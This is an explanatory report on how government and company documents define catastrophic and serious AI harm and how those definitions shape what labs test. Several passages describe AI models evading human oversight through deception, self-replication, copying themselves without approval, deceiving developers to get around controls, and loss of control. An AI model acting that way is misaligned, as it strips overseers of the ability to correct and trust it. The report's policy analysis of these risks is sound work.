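# How official documents define catastrophic and serious harm from AI, and what those definitions make labs test

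## How can the definition of a harm decide what gets tested?

Since 2023, governments and AI companies have published documents that identify the harms from advanced AI they consider most important to prevent. The first from governments included an executive order by President Biden and the Bletchley Declaration, which came out of a summit in England in November 2023. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the declaration placed particular safety risks at the "frontier" of AI, including misuse, problems of control and cybersecurity. Laws in the European Union and several US states followed. Companies also write their own policies, the earliest of which predates both the order and the declaration. Most of these documents define the harm they cover, usually with an adjective such as "severe" or "catastrophic" and sometimes with a number of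 deaths or dollars. The definition shapes which dangers a company's staff must look for in a new model, which tests they run, what they report to the authorities and what they may ignore.

Labs now test against definitions that their own earlier policies helped to shape. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first of these policies in September 2023, and eleven other companies followed. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from an AI governance research centre, the policies served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes their similarities to the companies, academics and civil society groups that advised on many of them at once.

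### Four basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Laws usually identify these models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train them. The EU's strictest duties apply from 10^25 operations, and California's law from 10^26. According to CSIS, in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as one of three models above both thresholds.

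An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. For example, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reports in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that Anthropic ran trials to see how much its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet would help novices with work relevant to biological weapons. Such trials measure uplift, or how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the tools they would otherwise have.

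A threat model is a step-by-step account of how an AI model could lead to a given harm. METR quotes one from Meta in which a small group of people with low or moderate skills learns enough from the model to carry out complex chemical and biological procedures, leading to the spread of known weapons of medium impact.

A safety framework is a published document in which a company sets out which severe risks it tracks, how it tests for them and how it responds to the results. For example, one entry in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic commits to maintaining filters against misuse, access controls and security measures for such a model.

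### The six parts of a harm definition

A definition of harm from AI can have six parts: the amount of harm, the causes that count, the link between model and harm, the exclusions, the models and uses covered, and whether the harm must already have happened. SB 53 contains all six. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, reproduces its text.

SB 53's harm threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The words "single incident" matter as much as the figures. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites FBI figures for 2024 of 859,532 internet crime complaints and $16.6 billion in losses, or about $19,000 per complaint. A model that doubled this kind of crime would cost victims billions of dollars a year, but the threshold would still be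 about 50,000 times the average loss. Legislators can avoid this problem by counting related incidents together. The EU's rules on digital incidents in finance do this for incidents with a common root cause, as *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) explains.

A harm can be large enough to meet a definition but still be excluded because of its cause. All the US state bills in the CSIS comparison list chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control. Most also list loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down an AI system. The EU also includes societal harms such as large-scale manipulation. If a model under full supervision made an ordinary error and opened the gates of a dam, the flood could kill hundreds of people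 without matching any of the causes on California's list.

A definition's causal wording sets how closely a model must be connected to a harm. California's SB 53 covers foreseeable risks that a model would "materially contribute" to the harm. Meta's framework is stricter and requires that the model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a further condition, that the outcome be "net new", meaning it could not be achieved with existing tools and resources. A model that made an already feasible attack much easier could therefore meet SB 53's wording but not Meta's.

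Exclusions in a definition change how a test is designed. California excludes risks from information that anyone can find in much the same form elsewhere, so a tester needs to know both whether a model will describe a dangerous procedure and whether a library or search engine would have supplied the same description. The other source cannot be a foundation model, the broad class of AI models that includes frontier models, so a lab cannot excuse its model's answers by showing that a competitor's model gives the same ones.

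Which models a definition covers also depends on a measurement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives training compute as an early example of a measure that can go wrong, and warns that a model with specialised training data may be dangerous in one field while scoring poorly on general tests. The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026) uses ability instead of size, so a model becomes a "covered frontier model" when its cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. SB 53 also covers internal use, since a company may run a model internally for months before anyone outside sees it.

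Definitions also differ in whether they cover harm that could happen or only harm that has happened. A test before release can only look for possible harm, so a definition limited to harm that has already happened cannot by itself require such a test.

### From the definition to the test

Nobody can test a model for "more than 50 deaths". A lab gets from a phrase like that to something measurable in several steps. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the EU, shows the whole chain for biological and chemical weapons:

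1. The definition covers foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, including harm on the scale of California's figures.
2. In the threat model, a novice with a basic technical background uses the model to create a known biological or chemical threat.
3. The capability threshold, the level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards, is meaningful help to that novice beyond what the tools of 2021 offered.
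4. The evaluations are tasks that stand in for this ability, with performance levels that OpenAI fixes in advance.
5. The decision on whether the model has crossed the threshold combines the scores with expert testing and other evidence. OpenAI then decides whether its safeguards reduce the risk enough for release.
6. The report, which SB 53 requires of large developers, summarises the assessments and their results.

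The law determines much of the first and last steps for the companies it covers, and those companies make most of the choices in between.

A definition of harm first affects testing through the choice of threat models. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind proposes identifying plausible ways for harm to arise, working out what a given attacker would gain from the model, and setting thresholds accordingly. Two competent teams could follow this method and choose different attackers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) observes that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. Practical obstacles further limit what gets tested. California's definition treats nuclear and biological weapons equally, but OpenAI prioritises biological tests, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear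 weapons development outside a classified setting.

The company also sets its own capability thresholds. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe the thresholds it uses but doesn't prescribe any. The EU's Code of Practice, which providers can voluntarily follow to show that they meet the AI Act's duties, is slightly stricter because it requires measurable thresholds, including at least one that the model has not reached. Labs express thresholds as capabilities because, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains, a model's capabilities are easier to evaluate than its risk.

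Ziosi and colleagues argue that capability thresholds capture the possibility of harm but often neglect the circumstances that make it likely, such as who wants to attack and with what resources. They compare these thresholds with those in older safety-critical industries, which set limits on the risk itself. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. They add that capability thresholds are poorly suited to some harms, especially violations of fundamental rights, because a model's performance on a task does not reveal them. Anterola and colleagues show that companies' thresholds for the same danger can also differ. OpenAI's "High" level for cyberattacks depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on the additional harm to expect from it, so the same model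 could reach OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's.

An evaluation also needs a baseline, and the labs choose different ones, which can change the result. OpenAI's biological and chemical threshold compares the model with the tools of 2021, and Google DeepMind's compares it with a world without generative AI. For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A later baseline makes the measured uplift from the same model smaller. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises frameworks that compare new models with earlier AI systems, because each small step can then look acceptable while the total danger grows. It also finds that company thresholds often don't specify whether the imagined attacker is a novice or an expert.

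Outsiders have trouble checking any of this because companies often rely on private tests. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. OpenAI calls its decision a "holistic judgment". It has sometimes used this discretion cautiously, treating models as past a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from their reports, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

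A lab may also test for a danger that its framework leaves out. An earlier version of Anthropic's framework named cyberattacks as a possible serious risk but left the threshold and the safeguards undecided. The February 2026 version dropped the category without settling either, but the company kept evaluating its models for cyberattacks, as Anterola and colleagues report. The company still learns what its models can do, but its framework does not commit it to stronger safeguards, whatever the results.

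### Risks to assess and incidents to report

Laws on frontier AI usually contain two definitions of harm, which readers often confuse. Companies must assess possible future harms that meet the definition of a risk, and report past events that meet the definition of an incident. In EU law, the European Commission's *Article 3* defines "risk" as the probability of harm combined with its severity. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 110* reproduces the Act's account of systemic risks, the large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models, which includes "reasonably foreseeable" effects on public health or democratic processes. According to the text in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), a "serious incident" is an event that has already led to harm, and the death of one person is enough.

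The confusion can distort comparisons between countries. CSIS finds the European approach broader after comparing the American figure of more than 50 deaths, which defines risks to assess, with the EU's list of serious incidents, which defines events to report. The EU's list should be compared with California's definition of a "critical safety incident", under which a single death or injury can also be enough if, for example, it results from loss of control of a model. The gap in the number of deaths comes largely from comparing definitions with different purposes, although the EU does cover more kinds of harm than California, as its account of systemic risk shows.

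The two definitions also treat a near miss differently. A model that almost caused a disaster is strong evidence of risk, but it may not count as an incident. While SB 53 was before the legislature, its drafters narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to a California Assembly committee analysis. One category in the final law requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. International aviation rules require no-blame investigations of near misses. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) finds that other security-critical sectors also count precursors to harm as incidents, and proposes the same for AI.

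Many countries do not yet have a rule on reporting serious incidents. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 105 records on serious-incident reporting. It found provisions that impose or recommend a duty to report in 27 of them and confirmed that the other 78 had none. This affects testing indirectly, because a company that records few near misses has less to learn from when it chooses its next threat models. OpenAI, for example, lists incident investigations among the sources for its risk assessments.

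### The documents compared

The table lists the main documents by date. The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. California's law has applied since 1 January 2026, the date given in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own approach and is separate from the framework it wrote for legal compliance.

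| Document | Date | Issuer | Legal force | Key word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | President Biden | Binding until its revocation in January 2025 | Serious |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Governments at the UK summit | Political declaration | Serious, catastrophic |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024 | Companies at the Seoul summit | Voluntary | Severe |
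| AI Act | In force August 2024 | European Union | Binding | Systemic (risks), serious (incidents) |
| Preparedness Framework, version 2 | April 2025 | OpenAI | Voluntary | Severe |
| Code of Practice | 2025 | European Union | Voluntary route to compliance | Systemic |
| Frontier Safety Framework, version 3 | September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Voluntary | Severe |
| SB 53 | September 2025 | California | Binding | Catastrophic (risks), critical (incidents) |
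| RAISE Act | December 2025 | New York | Binding | Catastrophic (risks), critical (incidents) |
| SB 315 | 2026 | Illinois | State legislation | Catastrophic (risks), critical (incidents) |
| Frontier Governance Framework | By May 2026 | OpenAI | Company document for legal compliance | Systemic, severe |
| Executive order on AI innovation and security | June 2026 | White House | Voluntary for companies | None; uses "covered frontier model" |
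| Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 | July 2026 | Anthropic | Voluntary | Catastrophic |

The adjectives in the last column can't be used to rank harms across documents, because the same word can refer to different levels of harm. California's threshold for a catastrophe is 51 deaths or serious injuries. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" only for the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and covers the statutory meaning in separate documents. OpenAI notes that its two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently.

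## What did the AI summits and other international texts say about catastrophic harm?

The Bletchley Declaration's only sentence about catastrophe says that the most significant capabilities of frontier models carry the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The European Union and 28 countries, including China, the United States and the United Kingdom, agreed to it. No summit since has produced wording as strong.

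The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) describes two ways AI could cause serious or catastrophic harm: intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which roughly means a model doing something its makers did not want and could not stop. The signatories were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about frontier systems amplifying risks such as disinformation. They did not say how much harm is catastrophic or where the line between "serious" and "catastrophic" falls, so a reader cannot tell whether 50 deaths would be catastrophic, or 50,000.

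The declaration covers more kinds of AI than many later documents do. It includes general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of 2023, as well as "relevant specific narrow AI" with capabilities that could cause harm. It could therefore cover a tool that only designs proteins, which the commitments companies made six months later would not, because they apply only to general-purpose models and systems.

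The declaration does not require anyone to run tests, but its signatories affirmed that developers of unusually powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing and evaluations. They encouraged these developers to be open about their plans for measuring dangerous capabilities, and left each country free to classify risks in its own way.

### How companies came to set their own thresholds

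Companies made the promise that bears most directly on testing, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024, at the second summit, in Seoul, that 16 companies had agreed to them. The first signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), more companies joined later, bringing the total to 20.

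AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each company undertook to:

1. assess the risks of its frontier models before deploying them and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
2. set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated;
3. check whether a model has breached those thresholds, and monitor how close it is;
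4. lay down in advance what it will do when a model reaches a threshold, which in the extreme means not developing or deploying the model at all;
5. publish a safety framework covering all this before the next summit, in France.

The text doesn't define "severe", list weapons or types of attack, or give any figures. Its notes define "frontier AI" and "home governments", and allow a company to base its thresholds on model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the setting in which people use the model, or other relevant factors. The only firm condition is that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached the threshold. So a company decides which harms are severe, how much risk is too much, how to measure that risk, and whether its own model has breached the threshold.

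Outsiders have only a weak role in this. Companies should take input on thresholds from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", and should give examples of intolerable situations. They must also explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and the public help to assess their risks. An early critique, *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, points out that this last item only commits companies to explain whether outsiders are involved, not to involve them.

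There was a reasonable case for leaving the definition to the labs in 2024, because the science was young, as the commitments themselves acknowledge, and governments had little to copy. According to the critique, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had even high-level thresholds at the time, and only Anthropic had mostly turned one into concrete tests. The critique still faulted the commitments for not mentioning scheming, alignment or control. It also faulted them for leaving out internal deployment, a lab's use of its own model before release, which it thought might account for much of the risk. A company could read the commitments' phrase "across the AI lifecycle" as either including or excluding internal use. California's SB 53 later settled that question for the companies it covers.

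By December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed published frameworks from 12 of the 20 companies that had made the promise: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI had published none. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts eight of the 20 as having failed to keep the promise, including all three Chinese signatories.

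Publishing a framework is also a weak test of whether a company kept its promise. Just after the deadline in February 2025, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the original 16 companies had missed at least some component of what they promised, and named Meta, xAI and Mistral AI among them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* assessed the contents of the 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, covering how each company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk, and gave low scores. It acknowledges that low scores may be natural in a field so much younger than aviation or nuclear power. Its more important criticism is that the commitments are too vague for an outsider to predict a company's decisions or to determine afterwards whether it kept its word. Such vagueness is hard to avoid when the promise behind the frameworks doesn't define its central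 word.

### What ministers meant by a severe risk

A day after the companies' announcement, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU agreed to the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). China did not sign it. The statement describes severe harm more fully than any other summit text and gives two examples.

The first is a model that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or the means of delivering them. This is a partial threat model. It identifies an attacker, a degree of help and the steps at which the help might come, so a lab could start designing uplift trials from it. It does not cover nuclear weapons or a government's own weapons programme. Cyberattacks are also missing, although the Bletchley signatories had singled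 out cybersecurity six months before. The ministers wrote only that severe risks "could be posed" in these ways, which does not rule out others.

In the second example, a model evades human oversight by getting around safeguards, by manipulation and deception, or by copying and adapting itself without explicit human approval. Here the ministers referred to a model's "capability or propensity", and the two require different evaluations. A tester can measure capability by instructing a model to deceive its overseers and seeing how well it does. To measure propensity, the tester has to set up a situation in which deception would be useful and see whether the model deceives without being told to.

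The ministers planned to help set thresholds rather than leave them entirely to the companies. They would work with industry, academics and civil society to identify the level at which a risk would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations" (before counting any safeguards), and hoped to have proposals ready for the summit in France. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described this as the first time that countries had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds. Until countries developed them, the most precise official description of the danger and the promise to test for danger would be in separate documents with different signatories.

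### How catastrophe dropped out of the summit texts

The Paris summit did not set shared thresholds. Its main text has none, and does not use the words "severe" or "catastrophic". EU delegations received the text a few days before the summit as the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). Its priorities are access to AI, innovation, jobs, sustainability and international cooperation. One short paragraph commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits and notes the voluntary commitments "launched there". The only AI risks it promises to keep addressing are those to information integrity. Transformer's *Leaked* reported that experts who read a leaked draft called it a "wasted opportunity".

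Sixty-one countries and regional blocs signed the statement, this time including China. The United States and the United Kingdom refused, for nearly opposite reasons. British officials agreed with much of the text but felt it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not adequately address the harder questions about national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The United States reportedly objected to the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". The statement did not define catastrophic harm, so neither government was objecting to a definition.

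The declaration from the fourth summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, goes further in the same direction. The text that India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published does not contain the words "risk" or "harm". The closest passage, on "Secure and Trusted AI", calls a better understanding of "potential security aspects" important. It also recognises the value of industry-led voluntary measures, and everything the declaration itself sets up is voluntary.

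This text had the most support of all. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that 88 countries and international organisations supported it at its release, and the ministry's list has 92, including the United States, the United Kingdom and China. Signing was consistent with existing American policy because the declaration imposed no obligations. A day before the text appeared, the White House official Michael Kratsios told delegates, "We totally reject global governance of AI." *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026) also reported on a new set of voluntary "frontier AI commitments" that the Indian government announced. They covered sharing data on how people use AI and improving its performance in under-represented languages, but did not explicitly mention the earlier summits' work on risk.

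Who attended and what the hosts wanted explain part of the change. The British summit had about 100 participants and a single theme. France invited more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, which CSIS thinks made consensus much harder, and President Macron wanted a message of optimism and investment. India wanted to talk about development. Some people welcomed the change. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI auditing company, told Perrigo that it was good to see a summit treat happiness and welfare as credible subjects. But the Seoul ministers' two examples still give labs more official guidance on which dangers to test for than the two later declarations do.

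### Severity in the Safety Report and the OECD definitions

Other international work carried on with the subject. The Bletchley summit gave rise to the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, with an advisory panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. For the 2026 edition Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. They cover eight risks in three groups:

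- **Malicious use:** criminal activity with AI-generated content, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
- **Malfunctions:** unreliable systems and loss of control.
- **Systemic risks:** disruption of labour markets and threats to human autonomy.

A risk did not have to be severe to be among the eight. Some, such as fraud and intimate images made without consent, are already causing documented harm, while others are more uncertain but could be severe. Loss of control has the strictest definition, because systems must operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". An AI agent that escaped for an afternoon before engineers shut it down would not meet that definition. On evidence from before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems still lacked the capabilities for loss of control but were improving in relevant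 areas. They make no policy recommendations, so including a risk places no duty on labs to test for it.

They also use "systemic" differently from EU law, applying it to the effects of widespread AI use across society and the economy. They class a biological attack with a model's help as malicious use, whereas EU law treats it as a systemic risk.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024). The paper proposes a scale for the severity of harm from any AI system, frontier or not, based on a review of more than 30 existing frameworks, standards and laws.

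| Term | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Hazard | An event that could plausibly lead to an incident, including a near miss |
| Serious hazard | An event that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster |
| Incident | Injury or harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment |
| Serious incident | A death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious violations of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment |
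| Disaster | A serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources |

"Disaster" is the term on the OECD scale closest to catastrophe, and its definition sets no minimum number of deaths. Perset and Aranda adapted it from the definitions used by the UN's disaster-reduction office and the Red Cross and Red Crescent federation, which depend on whether people can cope. An AI failure that killed 60 people would exceed California's threshold wherever it happened. On the OECD scale, it might be a disaster on a small island but only a serious incident in a large country with good hospitals. A long failure of a country's payment system could qualify as a disaster even if it killed no one.

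The scale also avoids the problem with California's "single incident", because an OECD incident can be a "series of events". Perset and Aranda chose that wording partly so that small incidents, such as a wave of frauds, could add up to a serious one.

Of the OECD's definitions, only the two for hazards are relevant to testing before release. Their phrase "could plausibly lead to" sets a much lower standard than SB 53's "materially contribute", and a lab that took it literally would have a very long list of things to test. The OECD does not require labs to test all of these. Perset and Aranda wrote the definitions for a common system of incident reporting and left each jurisdiction to decide what counts as serious and which hazards to address.

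### The catastrophic risks in China's framework

China joined the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi declarations, but its own documents are more specific about catastrophe than the Paris and New Delhi texts. The main one is the AI Safety Governance Framework. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* reports that TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, released version 2.0 on 15 September 2025, and that this version classifies risks in more detail and adds principles for grading them.

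The 2.0 text covers the misuse of AI for CBRN weapons, a wider category than the chemical and biological weapons named by the Seoul ministers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) lists this and effects on the labour market among the significant additions since the first version, and notes that the Communist Party's older concern with "information content risks" remains. The text also adds a separate governance principle on loss of control. In a commentary on the website of China's internet regulator, which China Daily reported, the Shanghai researcher Wang Yingchun wrote that the framework's core objective had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. Wang included "the long-term survival of humanity" among the things the framework protects, which goes further than the Bletchley signatories did.

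The framework is not legally binding. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first version as a governance "toolbox" of risks, principles and countermeasures, and the second version keeps its overall structure. The framework names CBRN misuse and loss of control but does not legally require Chinese developers to test for either. The Seoul commitments would have partly filled that gap for Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI if the three companies had published the frameworks they promised.

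## How have US executive orders defined the danger, and what have they asked labs for?

Presidents Biden and Trump have issued executive orders that define the danger from AI models differently. Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, listed three dangers and required companies to give the government their test results. Trump revoked it in January 2025. His own Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, covers only cyber capabilities and makes participation voluntary. By October 2026, his administration had also signed an accord with six companies and told all AI developers to report incidents.

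### The three dangers in Biden's order

Biden's order applied to what it called "dual-use foundation models". Its text, in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), first describes the kind of model. It has at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), learns from broad data and works across a wide range of contexts. The model must also perform very well at tasks that pose "a serious risk" to security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order gives three examples of how a model could pose such a risk:

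- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in a wide range of targets;
- permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

The list begins with "such as", so other dangers could also count. The order sets no minimum number of deaths or dollars in damage, unlike California's SB 53 two years later. Because the definition depends on what a model can do, a tester could apply it without estimating casualties. But the tester would still have to decide how far a barrier must fall before the change is "substantial", because the order doesn't specify this.

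A model met the definition even if its developer had added protections to stop users from reaching the dangerous capability. Testing only the finished product, which might refuse every dangerous request, would therefore not have been enough. A lab also needed to know what the model could do without those protections, and whether a little extra training would bring out a dangerous skill.

### What companies had to hand over

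Nobody can tell whether a model fits this definition before testing it, so Biden also used a threshold that a company could calculate in advance. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. This lower threshold could cover specialised biological tools that fell outside the definition because they were not useful across a wide range of contexts.

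Owners of large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' location and computing power. The cut-off was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second in one data centre. At that speed, a cluster would need about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations.

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Developers had to give the government three kinds of information: their training plans and the security around them, who held the model's weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-teaming. Red-teaming is a structured search for a system's flaws, often by testers who act as attackers.

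NIST, the federal standards agency, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to include the results of any red-teaming they had done on four subjects:

- help for non-state actors seeking biological weapons;
- the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities;
- the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events;
- self-replication.

This interim list differed from the definition's list of dangers. It left out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it covered self-replication but not deception. At that stage the order required disclosure more than testing. The list applied only to tests that a company "has conducted", so a lab that had never tested its model for help with biological weapons had no results to send.

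Biden gave part of the testing work to the Department of Energy, which was to build tools to evaluate whether models could produce nuclear, biological, chemical and other threats. The tools would have helped most with nuclear weapons, where secrecy limits what private labs can test.

The reporting duty did not last long. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported in January 2024 that companies would begin sending in their safety tests. That September, the Commerce Department proposed a rule for regular reporting, but it had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term.

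NIST had also signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models for testing before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The agreements did not cover every frontier company and had no provision for informing the public about the tests.

### Trump's order of June 2026

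Trump's order followed Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 of Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that on 21 May Trump declined to sign an earlier version, telling reporters that nothing should get in the way of America's lead over China. Earlier drafts had given the government 90 days of access to new models before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The version he signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days.

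Much of the White House order concerns defending American computer systems. Section 2 directs agencies to protect federal networks and to form a clearinghouse that finds software vulnerabilities and coordinates patches. It also directs them to make defensive tools easier to get for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Those tools include, "where appropriate", covered frontier models, the same models the government worries about in connection with attacks.

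Section 3 deals with the labs. It sets up the following process:

1. Officials develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process, which measures the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, determines the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The director must consult other officials first, including the National Cyber Director and the head of the cybersecurity agency CISA.
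3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is developing is covered.
4. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before release to the trusted partners. The order does not say how long a developer should then wait before releasing the model publicly. Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

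Section 4 tells the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) reads this section as a sign of closer scrutiny for businesses whose agents interact with outside systems.

The order doesn't specify how much harm a cyberattack must threaten, who the attacker might be or how much the model must help, so a company could read it and still not know whether its model is covered. The Congressional Research Service, which advises lawmakers, notes that the order doesn't define "covered frontier model". The service also warns that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers don't take part, officials set the criteria too narrowly or the review is too short to find the risks.

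| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of human control, and others that pose a serious risk | Advanced cyber capabilities |
| Amount of harm | "Serious risk", with no figure | Not stated |
| Trigger | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for mainly biological data, until the Commerce Department set other conditions | A classified threshold determined by the NSA director |
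| Duty on labs | Report training plans, security measures and red-team results | None; labs may offer up to 30 days' access |
| Source of the tests | Companies, using NIST guidance once available | Government, using a classified benchmark |
| Secrecy | Public definition and triggers | Classified threshold and benchmark |

### Planning tests against a secret threshold

A lab could tell before training whether it would have to report under the 2023 order by estimating how many computing operations it would use. Under the 2026 order, it can run its own cyber evaluations, but it doesn't know which tasks the NSA uses or what score would make a model covered. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (hightechir) argues that a developer can find out whether its model is covered only by approaching the government.

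This makes it hard for labs to plan. A lab can't set its own capability threshold just below the official one as an early warning, and it can't be sure when choosing a release date whether the government will want 30 days with the model first. The threshold may also move as officials update the benchmark. The order lets officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a lab that takes part could learn more about the threshold than one that doesn't.

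Keeping such a benchmark secret stops labs from training a model to score just under the threshold, and it might keep attackers from learning which techniques the NSA fears most. But the public then can't check whether the threshold is too high or too low, or whether officials apply it the same way to every company.

Like the benchmark, the voluntary framework that was supposed to explain how labs take part is secret. An official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it.

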